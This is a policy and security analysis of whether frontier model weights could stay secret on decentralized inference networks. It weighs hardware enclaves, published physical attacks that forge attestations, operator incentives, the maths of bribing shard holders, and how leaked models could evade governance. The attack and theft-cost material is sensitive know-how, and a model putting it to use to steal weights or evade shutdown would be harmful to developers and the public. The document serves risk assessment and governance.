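Some researchers have tried to use gaming cards by pairing them with a TEE on the processor. In *SecureInfer*, Nayan, Zhang and Sun (2025) protect weights by keeping sensitive steps inside SGX, an older Intel TEE that seals a single program, and sending disguised work to an RTX 4090. Their test model had only four layers and ran at 8.4 tokens a second, compared with 17.4 on the graphics card alone. They also assume that nobody can break into the TEE, which is in doubt when the operator holds the hardware. *SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues,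 2026) splits the work in a similar way but protects only prompts.

### The slowdown is small

Sealed hardware is much faster than the cryptographic methods. In 2025, Chrapek and colleagues measured the loss of throughput on a 7-billion-weight model. Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested much larger models on the newer B200 chip in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*.

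| Hardware | Model | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| One Intel server processor, TDX | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 5.5–10.7% |
| One Intel server processor, SGX | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 4.8–6.2% |
| One H100 GPU | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 4.4–7.5% |
| Four B200 GPUs | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights | about 1.5% |
| Eight B200 GPUs | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights | about 3% |

Badly configured software can still lose 30 to 40 percent of its speed. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in good results, but their comparisons are careful because each pair of runs used the same machine and disks and differed only in whether the protection was on. They measured speed and assumed the protection was secure.

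These figures easily meet the report's requirements for speed and cost. The hardware's memory capacity matters as much as its speed. Each B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so a server with eight has about 1.46 terabytes. A trillion-weight model at one byte per weight would fit on one server and leave more than 400 gigabytes for users' text. Its tokens would not have to cross the internet between layers, but a single seal would protect the entire model.

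### The person with the screwdriver

The makers of these chips assume that whoever houses the machine will not tamper with the hardware. In a commercial cloud, the company that runs the software usually owns the building too. AMD designed SEV-SNP to protect against that company's software but, according to its primer, assumes the company will not carry out invasive physical attacks. This is reasonable for a large cloud provider, which has guards, cameras and a reputation to protect. It is not reasonable on a permissionless network, where the operator who houses the machine is also the person the hardware is supposed to keep out.

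Since October 2025, researchers have demonstrated four attacks on sealed hardware. Each used a small device fitted between the processor and its memory, and each team controlled the machine's software, as any operator would.

| Attack | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained | Vendors' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Under $50 | Protected data on Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP servers with older DDR4 memory | Intel: outside its guarantee |
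| WireTap, 2025 | About $1,000 | An attestation key from Intel SGX, also with DDR4 | Intel: outside its guarantee |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines with current DDR5 memory; signing keys from a sealed AMD machine | Intel and AMD: outside their guarantees |
| DDRop, 2026 | $159 in parts | Protected memory and forged attestations on up-to-date Intel TDX; also affects SEV-SNP | Told in advance |

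KU Leuven researchers built Battering RAM with colleagues in Birmingham, and the university presented the attack as evidence that the promise to shield data even from the cloud provider doesn't fully hold. The Hacker News (2025) listed Phala's network among the blockchain systems that WireTap could expose. With no patch available, Intel recommended running servers in physically secure places.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) matters most for a network with NVIDIA chips. With an Intel attestation key, the researchers could sign false certificates for any machine, and they could also present another computer's genuine NVIDIA certificate as their own. Without breaking the GPU itself, they ran AI work with no protection while passing both the Intel and NVIDIA checks. An operator who deceived a developer's key server this way would receive the key to the weights on an unsealed machine.

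TDX's optional stricter mode would not stop an operator from stealing the weights. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) could read another customer's protected memory only in the default mode, but they could forge an attestation in both. A weight thief doesn't need to read another customer's memory, because the operator can start a rogue virtual machine, pass it off as the approved code and request the key.

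Neither Intel nor AMD has promised to stop this kind of attack. In its *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement, Intel says it still considers physical attacks of this type out of scope. In its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* notice, AMD gives the same reason for planning no fix after another report of a physical attack. A developer that relied on these chips in a stranger's house would be using them against the manufacturers' advice.

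The attacks are also cheap compared with the tens of millions of dollars it costs to train a frontier model. An operator who already owns a suitable server, and is earning money from it, could attack the protection with less than $1,000 of equipment. Few people have the necessary skill, but that may soon change because De Meulemeester and colleagues released their designs and firmware as open source.

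Some attacks don't require touching the hardware. XCA's *Mior* (2026) is an attack on SEV-SNP that can read and change protected memory or forge a valid attestation. *SKYFALL*, another attack on AMD processors, lets privileged software extract data from sealed virtual machines. Unmitigated Risk, a blog with a timeline of such breaks, lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that extracted model weights. Software flaws are usually easier to fix than physical ones, and a key server can refuse machines that haven't installed the fix, but this doesn't help with weights that have already leaked.

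### What happened to the networks that use it

Networks that already run on TEEs had trouble in autumn 2026. Andrew Miller, who audits such systems as a volunteer, reviewed several of them that November. His *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets, known as canaries, in prompts sent to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many providers, then disconnected three of them, apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala.

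Phala runs all its inference in TEEs to protect prompts, but the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, so the breach was not the hardware failure it appeared to be. The attacker had also broken into a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, most of Phala's traffic, and after 11 November it sent none. Miller notes that providers specializing in TEEs handle at most 0.5 percent of OpenRouter's tokens, which makes even one case stand out, but one provider out of three is too small a sample to show much about TEEs in general.

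Secret weights might have stayed secret in the Phala incident. A customer who sends a prompt without checking the attestation gets no warning that the protection is off, but a developer's key server would check it every time. If the bypass showed up in the attestation, the server would withhold the key and the model would not start.

The break-in at NEAR AI is more worrying for weights. NEAR AI also uses TEEs to keep prompts private, and between 6 and 8 November an attacker ran malicious code on its system. The main flaw was in SGLang, a widely used open-source program for serving models, which was running inside the sealed area. NEAR AI had left SGLang's administrative functions without a password, and a bug in its own software let an outsider reach them. The hardware worked as intended, but the approved code it sealed was vulnerable. An attacker running code next to a secret model could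 presumably have read the weights.

Independent checking had come close to preventing this. teemoon, a company that makes an app for NEAR AI, had flagged the missing password in August but missed the two steps the attacker later used. Miller found only one professional audit of the software underlying Phala's and NEAR AI's systems, and no bug bounty covering either. Four volunteer reviews, one of them Miller's, overlooked a flaw in the encryption used by Venice, a reseller, that would let an insider read customers' answers. A frontier developer could afford far better auditing and would write much of the code itself. But it would still depend on a lot of software written by others, and one exploitable bug could expose the model on every node that ran it.

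Darkbloom takes a different approach that suits machines people have at home. Eigen Labs built it to pay Mac owners for running models, and the company's *Cost-efficient private AI inference* describes how it hides customers' prompts from those owners. A key made inside Apple's secure hardware identifies each Mac, and only that Mac can decrypt the requests sent to it. The operating system blocks debugging tools and memory inspection while the model runs.

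Eigen Labs claims to remove the practical software routes to a prompt, which is a weaker claim than resisting physical tampering by the owner. The model runs in a locked-down process rather than in a sealed area that covers the processor and GPU, so the protection fails if the owner can subvert the operating system. That may be good enough for prompts, because an owner who got through would see only the requests sent to that Mac. Darkbloom's promise doesn't cover weights, and the models on its price list, including Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, are public anyway.

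The largest developers are also interested in private inference. Miller reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both published papers on it, and that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing the approach. Miller describes the aim as proving to customers that nobody else can read their prompts. If the developers run these systems in buildings they control or have vetted, success would be good evidence that the software works at scale, but almost no evidence about whether a stranger could extract the weights.

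### A data center and a spare room

The same chip protects a secret far better in a guarded building, mainly because fewer people can reach it. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that a rogue technician, someone who tampers with the equipment before delivery, or a government that compels access could plausibly install their device in a data center. Each would need to reach a particular server unnoticed and also gain control of its software. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that machines in tightly guarded places resist these attacks better because the attacker has to install something on the machine itself.

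At home, the operator has both kinds of access from the first day. DDRop takes minutes to install, which is a constraint for an intruder in a server room but not for an owner at home. Nobody is there to notice a failed attempt, and the operator can buy a second machine to practice on. The network might detect an unusual interruption, but home machines disconnect often.

A government that can order a data center to admit its agents can order someone running a node at home to do the same. A developer choosing ten data centers can avoid the countries that worry it most, but there is no reliable way to verify where a permissionless network's nodes are.

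### The defenders' case

Defenders of TEEs don't dispute the attacks. AMD's primer argues that they confirm the decision to leave physical attacks outside the guarantee, and that a TEE is valuable because it reduces what its users have to trust. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier took the opposite view of TEE.fail in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), writing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The primer is right about a customer who trusts a cloud company's physical security but not all of its software, but Schneier's objection is decisive for a network of strangers, where the hardware has no trusted physical security.

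The better argument for TEEs on such a network is that they make theft harder. Without a TEE, any operator can copy the weights with a single command, while stealing them from one takes special equipment, considerable skill and a willingness to commit a crime. Most operators would never try, but the network needs nearly all of them to fail or abstain. For 1,000 operators to keep the weights secret as well as 30 trusted employees would, TEEs would have to make each paid stranger more than thirty times less likely to leak them than a vetted employee, and the published attacks make that hard to believe.

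Vetting the operators is much more promising. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain networks have been adding checks that a machine sits in a secure cloud data center. Some are going further by listing individual processors in places known to be secure, so that no other chip can receive secrets. *TEE Anchor* similarly proposes that an organization endorse the machines. A list would stop an outsider from using a key taken from an unlisted processor, but it would not stop the host of a listed processor from using a key taken from that one. The developer would therefore be relying on the host's honesty and security again, with the sealed chip as an extra barrier.

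That extra barrier is worth having, and a developer could strengthen it by splitting the model. Suppose eight listed data centers with different owners each hold one shard, and the key server never gives any of them the key to another. A thief would then have to break the seal at all eight to steal the whole model. With 10 milliseconds between neighboring sites, the network would add 80 milliseconds per token, so output could not exceed 12 tokens a second. That is fast enough for chat but slow for a model that reasons at length. As with MPC, the owners must be truly separate.

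New processors could make home machines more secure. Chuang and colleagues trace TEE.fail to a form of memory encryption in which the same data at the same address always looks the same once encrypted. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers avoided this weakness but could protect only 512 megabytes, while the server version covers a terabyte. DDRop exploits a different weakness, which is that the processor can't tell whether the data it reads back is current. A future chip might fix both weaknesses and still protect as much memory as the server version, but it would remain exposed to more invasive attacks, such as opening the chip package. Intel has indicated that it cannot fix the encryption on existing processors with an update, so a developer waiting for better chips would have to refuse every server that operators own today.

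## Whether node operators could be paid enough to serve and not to leak

If honest work pays well enough and operators who leak lose enough, a network might keep the weights secret even though its operators could break the protection. Whether that is realistic depends on what operators earn now and how much a thief could offer them.

### How operators earn money

Petals doesn't pay its volunteers, but most newer networks pay their node operators. Long (2025) argued in *A Third Path* that volunteers will never supply enough computing power to train the most advanced models.

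Darkbloom pays Mac owners for each token they serve. According to the company, owners keep the whole fee during its public test and can charge less than the platform's price but not more. Darkbloom also pays a base reward for staying online, from $10 a month for a Mac with 24 gigabytes of memory to $40 for one with 512. The reward comes from a fixed monthly pool, so the company doesn't guarantee it.

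Bittensor pays mostly with new cryptocurrency. Its protocol creates a token called TAO and divides it among the subnets. Since November 2025, a subnet's share has depended on how much TAO investors move into or out of it, averaged over about 87 days (Gaspar, 2026, *State of Bittensor*). A subnet can therefore earn more by attracting investors than by serving customers.

The subsidy to Chutes alone is about three times the revenue of the whole Bittensor network. Chutes receives 14.4 percent of the new tokens, worth about $52 million a year, which its creator, miners and validators share, according to figures from the research firm Pine Analytics that AMBCrypto reported. Gaspar puts the revenue of all of Bittensor at a little over $17 million a year. Pine Analytics warned that when the supply of new tokens next halves, Chutes would have to roughly double its prices, lose miners, or rely even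 more heavily on the subsidy.

Some of that subsidy never reaches the people who own the machines. In April 2026, 67 of Bittensor's 128 subnets were destroying at least 99 percent of the tokens meant for miners, which supports the subnets' token prices by reducing sales. Chutes spends all or most of its revenue buying back its own token, which was still 78 percent below its 2025 peak. Even Gaspar, whose data firm benefits from interest in Bittensor, reports the criticism that Bittensor overpays for what it has produced.

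### Prices and traffic

Darkbloom's *Cost-Efficient Private AI Inference on Verified Macs* advertises prices "about 50% lower" than those of typical providers. It charges 7 cents per million output tokens for OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS 20B, against 14 cents elsewhere. Darkbloom chose the comparison itself, and its discount labels are imprecise. Its newer price list, *The compute grid powered by people*, labels one version of Google's Gemma 4 as 50 percent lower, but the listed price of 25 cents is 72 percent lower than the 90 cents it is compared with.

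A discount like this can disappear quickly. In October 2026 Darkbloom told its members to expect lower earnings, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm that lets you rent out your idle Mac for AI inference*. The price of Anthropic's tokens had fallen from $2.65 per million in May to 62 cents. Kydo, a researcher at Eigen Labs, said data centers had raised the output of each NVIDIA cluster about twentyfold during the year, and could cut prices by 90 percent and still make a 50 percent profit. If so, their costs are about a twentieth of what they charge, and free hardware gives a Mac owner little advantage. Kydo had a reason to blame the market for falling pay, but falling prices are a serious problem for anyone selling tokens from home.

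Networks that rent out whole GPUs advertise even larger savings. Allen and colleagues cite claims by Theta of 50 to 70 percent and by Akash of 70 to 85 percent, compared with Amazon's cloud. They warn that the price per GPU-hour can mislead, because customers need tokens rather than GPU time. A GPU that rents for half the price but spends half its time waiting for the network saves nothing. They also want the industry to publish direct cost comparisons, which are still scarce.

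The networks' share of the market is small. Seven crypto-based AI providers processed 226 billion tokens a day in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Seven Crypto-Native AI Providers Processed 226 Billion Tokens a Day in October* (2026). Venice handled about 87 billion of those, though as a reseller it may pass much of that work to other companies' machines. The OpenRouter marketplace handled 790 trillion tokens that month, or about 25 trillion a day, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026). Even if all seven providers' tokens went through OpenRouter, they would make up under 1 percent of its traffic. The seven providers' volume grew 7.5-fold between January and October while OpenRouter's grew almost 25-fold, so their share probably shrank by about two-thirds.

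### One gaming PC's account

Tom's Hardware put earnings on Darkbloom at $1.23 a day, evidently for one Mac. A gaming PC that earned the same amount from the same kind of work would keep about half of it. The account below assumes:

- a price of 25 cents per million output tokens, and a card that writes 1,000 tokens a second across all its users when busy
- a PC that draws 700 watts when working and 100 watts when waiting, with electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour
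- a $2,000 card that wears out after 20,000 hours of work.

| One day | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fees for 4.9 million tokens, about 82 minutes' work | $1.23 |
| Electricity while working | −$0.14 |
| Wear on the card | −$0.14 |
| Electricity while waiting for requests | −$0.34 |
| Left for the owner | $0.61 |

That comes to about $220 a year. More of the PC's running cost comes from waiting for jobs than from doing them, so the owner's main problem is a shortage of customers. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* describes two new companies that want to pay gamers for this kind of work, both using smaller open models, and calls their profitability unproven.

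Without protection, the work costs 28 cents in electricity and wear. Protection raises that cost, and the table multiplies the 28 cents by one slowdown figure for each method.

| Protection | Slowdown | Cost of the day's work | Left for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $0.28 | $0.61 |
| Scrambled shards (UPMs) | 1.03 | $0.29 | $0.60 |
| Sealed hardware (TEEs) | 1.08 | $0.30 | $0.59, if the card had a TEE |
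| Secret sharing (MPC) | 1,000 | $280 | a loss of about $279 |
| Homomorphic encryption | 15,000 | $4,200 | a loss of about $4,200 |

The owner breaks even at a slowdown of a little over three. The figure for MPC is the low end of the published range, but it may still be unfair to MPC, because much of the delay is spent waiting for messages, and the card could do other work meanwhile. Even counting only the arithmetic, MPC still falls short of breaking even. Each host does two to three times the multiplications of an unprotected model, and three hosts share one fee, so the same income has to cover six to nine times the work.

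TEEs barely reduce an operator's margin, but gaming cards don't have them. An H100 does, but its $30,000 price, spread over five years, comes to more than $16 a day before electricity, which only a busy, professionally run machine could earn back. Scrambling is the only method that runs on a gaming card and leaves a hobbyist any margin, but it offers much weaker protection than MPC.

### What a secret model could pay

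The developer of a secret frontier model could pay operators more because the model sells for more. Inferse (2026), a price-comparison site, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. That output price is forty times what Darkbloom charges for Gemma 4.

Long chains use up most of that advantage. A trillion-weight model at one byte per weight, spread over 64 cards with 32 gigabytes each, leaves about half the memory free for users' text. If each text needs 9.6 gigabytes of cache, as in a model the size of GPT-3, the chain can serve 109 users at once. At 40 milliseconds a hop, each user gets a token every 2.56 seconds, so the chain writes about 43 tokens a second. At $10 per million tokens, it earns $37 a day, or 57 cents per card.

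Newer models use much less cache. With a tenth as much, the chain could serve ten times as many users and take in $5.75 per card per day, or about $2,100 a year. Fees for reading prompts would add to that, perhaps several times that amount where users send long documents. But this also assumes that the chain is always full and that the developer passes on all the revenue, so $2,100 is a reasonable estimate of what a shard holder could hope to earn.

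### What a thief could pay

A thief could offer a shard holder much more than the network pays. RAND's figure of $78 million for training GPT-4 is a conservative estimate of the price of a frontier model's weights today, because training costs have risen. Split across 64 shards, that is $1.2 million per shard, or about 580 years of a shard holder's earnings.

Stolen weights sell for less if buyers can wait for a comparable open model. The best open models trail the proprietary ones by about four months, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in Novaknown's *Rented AI Is the 1960s Computer Utility, and Your Laptop Wins* (2026). A buyer with no urgent need would therefore pay only for a few months' head start. But even if that cut the value of the weights by 90 percent, a thief could still offer each shard holder about $120,000, or 58 years' earnings. If a developer withholds a model as dangerous,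 buyers have no open equivalent to wait for, and a government might pay far more than the training cost to get the model.

The thief also doesn't have to pay the full price, because a popular model has many replicas and any copy of a given shard will do. Suppose one operator in twenty would sell a shard for $10,000, almost five years' pay. If there are 100 replicas, the chance that at least one holder of every shard is willing to sell is

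$$\left(1-0.95^{100}\right)^{64} \approx 0.68$$

and the whole model costs $640,000, less than 1 percent of what it cost to train. With 10 replicas the chance is practically zero. The thief would have to reach thousands of operators without any of them alerting the developer, which is a real obstacle, although an anonymous offer online could reach them all at once. Scrambling the shards wouldn't help, since the thief could ask all 64 sellers to copy theirs at the same moment.

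### How large a deposit would have to be

Many networks take deposits from their operators. For a deposit to deter a sale, what the operator expects to lose has to exceed the bribe:

$$p\,(D+F) > B$$

where $p$ is the chance that the network can prove who leaked, $D$ the deposit, $F$ the future earnings that a banned operator gives up, and $B$ the bribe. A thief who values the model at $V$ and needs $n$ shards can offer each seller $V/n$ on average. Leaving out $F$, which is tiny here, the deposit has to be at least $V/(np)$. With $V$ at $78 million and 64 shards, this gives:

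| Chance of proving who leaked | Deposit per machine | Yearly return the owner would want on it, at 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.2 million | $61,000 |
| 10% | $12 million | $610,000 |
| 1% | $122 million | $6.1 million |

Even if every leak were detected, the deposit would be about 600 times the price of the card. The developer would have to pay the owner at least $61,000 a year to compensate for tying up that money, about thirty times what the card could earn. For ten replicas, the deposits would total $780 million, ten times the value of the model. Cutting the model into more shards shrinks each deposit but leaves the total unchanged. Deposits this large would also exclude people lending out gaming PCs, leaving only substantial businesses.

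In practice $p$, the chance of proving a leak, is close to zero. Networks seize deposits for downtime and wrong computations, according to Basis Desk's *Tokenized GPU Compute Markets, Explained* (2026). Other machines can detect both by timing a node or repeating its work. An operator who copies a shard still returns correct answers on time, so other machines see no sign of the copying. As $p$ approaches zero, the deposit needed to deter a sale grows without limit.

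A developer could try to raise $p$ by marking the shards, changing a few weights slightly so that every operator has a distinct copy. The network could then pay part of an operator's deposit to anyone who produced that operator's marked shard. This would help because buyers would have a reason to report sellers, and operators would have to distrust every offer.

But the marks are probably easy to remove. Models work almost as well when their weights are stored less precisely, as Petals showed with BLOOM, so a seller could round the weights or add a little noise before handing them over. A buyer with two copies of the same shard could compare them to find the differences. The developer also knows every mark, so it could fake evidence and seize an honest operator's deposit. And if a buyer runs the stolen model in private, nobody can check its weights.

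Deposits would have two further weaknesses even if marking worked. An attacker who runs many nodes gets the deposits back on leaving the network, so they tie up the attacker's money only temporarily. The network would have to hold them for as long as the secret mattered. A deposit in the network's own token may also be worth much less by the time of a leak. In April 2026 Covenant, an AI lab that ran three of Bittensor's fifteen largest subnets, announced that it was leaving and sold its tokens. The prices of those tokens fell by as much as 40 percent almost immediately, and TAO fell 24 percent within hours. News that a network had leaked a frontier model could easily cause as large a fall.

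Paying operators in ordinary money helps a little, because it makes them identifiable. Darkbloom pays through Stripe, a payments company that collects bank details and any identification it needs. An identifiable operator who leaks the weights risks prosecution as well as a lost deposit, which would deter many people. But the threat of prosecution only works if someone can work out which operator leaked.

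### Giving operators a share of the model

Pluralis would instead let the people who contribute computing own part of the model. Long argues that secrecy makes this possible. If anyone could download the weights, a rival could serve the model without paying its contributors, and they would earn nothing. If no participant ever has all the weights, users' fees can go to the people who trained and host the model. Current prices support the first half of this argument. Operators who serve open models compete with everyone else who has the same weights, and a Darkbloom Mac earns $1.23 a day.

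Unlike a deposit, ownership also penalizes a leaker even if the network can't prove who leaked the model, because every owner's share loses value when the leaked model starts to compete with the original.

But each operator's share would be too small to deter a leak. If 100 replicas of 64 shards are owned equally by their 6,400 operators, each share of a $78 million model is worth about $12,000. A thief needs only one copy of each shard, so can offer $1.2 million per shard. That is 100 times the value of a share because there are 100 replicas, so the deterrent weakens as a more popular model needs more replicas. If the buyer uses the stolen copy quietly, the shares might not lose any value.

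Long wrote about models that a community trains together. A frontier developer, by contrast, already has the weights and the income from them, so giving shares to strangers would mean trading part of its main asset for a deterrent a hundred times too weak.

### Whether a developer needs these machines

Developers want more computing power. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. According to Novaknown, OpenAI has halved the usage included in its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan, though that may reflect its losses as much as a shortage of chips. A company that can't get enough chips might well consider using idle hardware.

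The idle consumer hardware is less useful than it sounds. Salad lists more than 60,000 consumer GPUs active on its network each day, according to Tom's Hardware. If each had 32 gigabytes of memory, which is generous, together they could hold about 940 replicas of the trillion-weight model. At the better figure of $5.75 per card per day, the whole fleet would bring in about $31 million a quarter. OpenAI's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $5.7 billion, according to Novaknown, more than 180 times as much.

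The developer also has to weigh the savings against the cost of a leak. The fleet's output would sell for about $126 million a year. Suppose producing it in a data center costs half of that, and the network can produce it for half the data center's cost. The developer would then save about $31 million a year. Four months of revenue at OpenAI's first-quarter rate come to about $7.6 billion. If a leak cost a company of that size a tenth of that amount, the savings would justify the risk only if the chance of a leak were below about 4 percent a year. The chance is unlikely to be that low on a network whose weights could be stolen for $640,000.

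Spare data-center GPUs would be far more valuable, since they have enough memory to avoid long chains of machines and many of them support TEEs. But a developer can rent those directly from named companies, under contract, and inspect the buildings. A decentralized network could help find the spare machines and schedule work on them, but letting strangers join it would add risk without much more capacity.

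A developer short of chips can also run open models on decentralized networks, which doesn't expose its proprietary weights. Allen and colleagues consider work that can wait, such as summarizing meetings and reviewing documents, a promising use for these networks, and open models can do much of it. OpenAI's GPT-OSS already runs on Darkbloom's Macs. Each job moved to an open model frees secure chips for proprietary models.

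## Whether such networks would spread withheld models

A developer that loses its weights loses income, but if the model is dangerous, most of the harm falls on people who had no say in where it ran. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were already debating in November 2026 whether to keep their strongest models inside the companies.

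A developer would most naturally use a decentralized network to serve a model with paying customers. A model kept inside the company has no outside customers, so its developer would run it on strangers' machines only if the company lacked enough chips for its own work.

A network could give untrusted people access to either sort of model by leaking its weights, by letting anyone use it without screening, or by serving weights stolen elsewhere. The table compares these routes with the ways models already spread.

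| Route | What outsiders get | How likely | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node operators copy the weights | The whole model, without its filters | High on a permissionless network, much lower at vetted sites | No |
| Anyone uses the model unscreened | Its answers | Low if the developer handles every request, near certain if nobody does | The owner can stop the service, if there is an owner |
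| An ownerless network serves stolen weights | Answers for the public, often weights for the hosts | Low today, since it needs a theft first | Almost certainly not |
| Theft from the developer | The whole model | One or two known leaks of frontier models by 2024 | No |
| Distillation (training an imitation on a model's answers) | A partial copy of its abilities | High for any model on sale | No, but the developer can close accounts |
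| Open release | The whole model | Certain when a developer chooses it | No |

### Copies taken from the nodes

On a network with 100 replicas, a thief might buy a complete set of readable shards for about $640,000. Researchers have defeated sealed server chips with less than $1,000 of equipment. The developer keeps its own copies, which could still be stolen, so a network adds another way to steal the model.

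Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, lists fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Barnett rates losing track of existing chips as "difficult" to reverse, and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model, including by covert theft, as almost impossible. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors strict limits on frontier development, but the reasoning here doesn't depend on that view. Nobody can verify that every copy of a file is gone. If a thief shared the weights with only a few people, the authorities might stop the weights from spreading further but could hardly confirm that they had succeeded.

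A leak also means governments have to look for much smaller installations. Barnett says training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while running it takes only a few. If 16 GPUs are enough, inspectors have to find an installation about 600 to 6,000 times smaller. Barnett therefore prefers rules that restrict training and leave people free to run existing models, an approach that works only as long as no dangerous model gets out.

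### Answers without screening

A network can keep a model's weights secret while letting anyone use the model. Long and colleagues acknowledge this problem with UPMs, their scheme for scrambling the shards. Because nobody holds the whole model, nobody can inspect or disable its weights. They say this prevents safety evaluations and content moderation, and could help people run harmful services "without fear of takedown or forensic analysis".

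They suggest that a diverse group of participants jointly monitor the model's behavior and enforce usage policies, with a continuous public log of test results. The testing part is workable because an outsider can send the model dangerous requests and record its answers without seeing any weights, although examining its internal workings would be much harder. So the admission about safety evaluations is slightly too broad.

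Enforcement is much weaker. Only the nodes at the two ends of a chain handle readable text, while those in the middle receive scrambled numbers. Participants could therefore screen requests only by trusting the end nodes to read everyone's prompts, which would take away customers' privacy. A node that refused a request would also lose the fee, and the network might pass the request to another node with the same layers.

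A developer avoids unscreened use by keeping the first and last layers on its own servers, so the risk arises mainly in networks that have no owner or whose owner has given up control.

Unscreened use also makes distillation easier. A developer that sells access directly can close the accounts of customers who collect answers in bulk to train their own models, but a network that takes anonymous payment may not have customer accounts.

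### Stolen weights and the missing off-switch

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains that a peer-to-peer network has no central choke point and that new nodes can join without approval. No training protocol was fully decentralized in mid-2025, though some developers were aiming for it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the lack of a single point of control for regulators to target the "no off-switch problem". Both works are about training, but the problem is at least as bad for serving a finished model.

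Suppose 6,400 operators hold 100 replicas of a stolen model in 64 shards, and police in many countries manage to shut down nine-tenths of them at random. The chance that the survivors still hold every shard is

$$\left(1-0.9^{100}\right)^{64} \approx 0.998$$

The traffic would not reveal them either, because a chain that generates 43 tokens a second, at 24 kilobytes per token, sends about 8 megabits a second over each link, roughly as much as a high-definition video stream.

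But a thief who only wants to use the model privately doesn't need a network. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimated the cost of hardware that a developer could hide from regulators. By those estimates, a cluster of 16 H100s would cost about $800,000 and one of 50 older A100s about $700,000. With 80 gigabytes on each card, the clusters have 1.3 and 4 terabytes of memory. Barnett notes that the top open models take up about one terabyte, so either cluster could hold one.

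A network is more useful to a thief who wants to offer the model to the public. With ordinary sharding, the hosts would also receive the stolen weights, and the thief would soon have competitors. UPMs could prevent that, which would make them attractive to someone selling access to a stolen model.

Present-day networks are easier to stop than the calculation suggests, because most of their customers arrive through a few companies. Phala lost most of its traffic when OpenRouter dropped it, and Darkbloom relies on Stripe to pay its operators. Both companies are subject to court orders, and pressure on them would keep most people from using a stolen model. It would do little to stop a determined minority from connecting to the nodes directly.

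### How models spread already

Open release spreads capable models faster than any of these routes. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, and that much of this use was hard to track. They also concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the training data.

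*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor, among the companies that congressional committees examined. The committees compared Chinese open-weight models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which small American carriers kept buying after a 2012 warning because it was cheap and worked. They expect removing the models later to take years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars. The companies are easy to identify, and they briefed Congress on the models they run. A government that struggles to track their use of open models would have far more trouble tracking a network of anonymous hosts.

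This spread lowers the harm from a leaked commercial model, because open models would match it within months anyway. But they may have no equivalent of a model that its developer withholds as dangerous. In that case, a network would do more damage than distillation, which requires access to the model's answers. The network would also add a second way for the model to spread, since the only ordinary one left would be theft from the developer.

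### What scattered machines do to compute governance

Compute governance means using control over AI chips and data centers, or information about them, to enforce rules on AI. Toth and Oprisa, citing earlier research, say it is powerful because governments can detect computing hardware, deny it to people and measure it, and because the hardware's supply chain is concentrated. They present decentralized training as a direct attack on this point of control.

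Rahman says frontier data centers use too much power and land to hide, so power-grid data and satellite images reveal them. Inference can already run on clusters too small to show up this way, even without a network. A network adds a way to combine such clusters.

Regulators also benefit from knowing who owns the chips. Barnett says the vast majority of AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers, and recommends limiting direct sales to small buyers and offering them cloud access instead. Decentralized networks encourage the opposite by paying people to own hardware. The effect is still small. Even if Chutes' entire subsidy of about $52 million a year went on H100s at $30,000 each, it would buy about 1,700, a fraction of what one frontier training run uses.

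Export rules keep advanced chips out of certain countries, but customers there can use chips elsewhere through a network that doesn't verify customers' identities. Owners of smuggled chips could also earn money by joining such a network. Barnett proposes requiring new chips to prove their location to function. This would help developers as much as regulators, because today's attestation doesn't show where a machine is, and developers could then refuse nodes in hostile countries.

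Identity checks on cloud customers require a company that can carry them out. Researchers have proposed that the United States require cloud providers to identify customers who do advanced AI work, as banks must identify theirs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that a customer could split a training run among several providers to keep each part below the reporting threshold, much as money launderers split deposits. On a permissionless network, the customer would not need to split the run, because nobody checks identities. A developer that handles every request itself can still identify its customers, even if it doesn't own the machines.

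### Which machines would do the work

Network delay is the main obstacle to decentralized inference. Rahman found that it has no significant effect on distributed training, because clusters can work separately and exchange large updates occasionally. In the simulations, $31 million of hardware in unregistered clusters, connected at 100 megabits a second, was enough to train past the EU's threshold for the riskiest models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) is therefore only partly right that the governance problem of distributed training carries over to inference.

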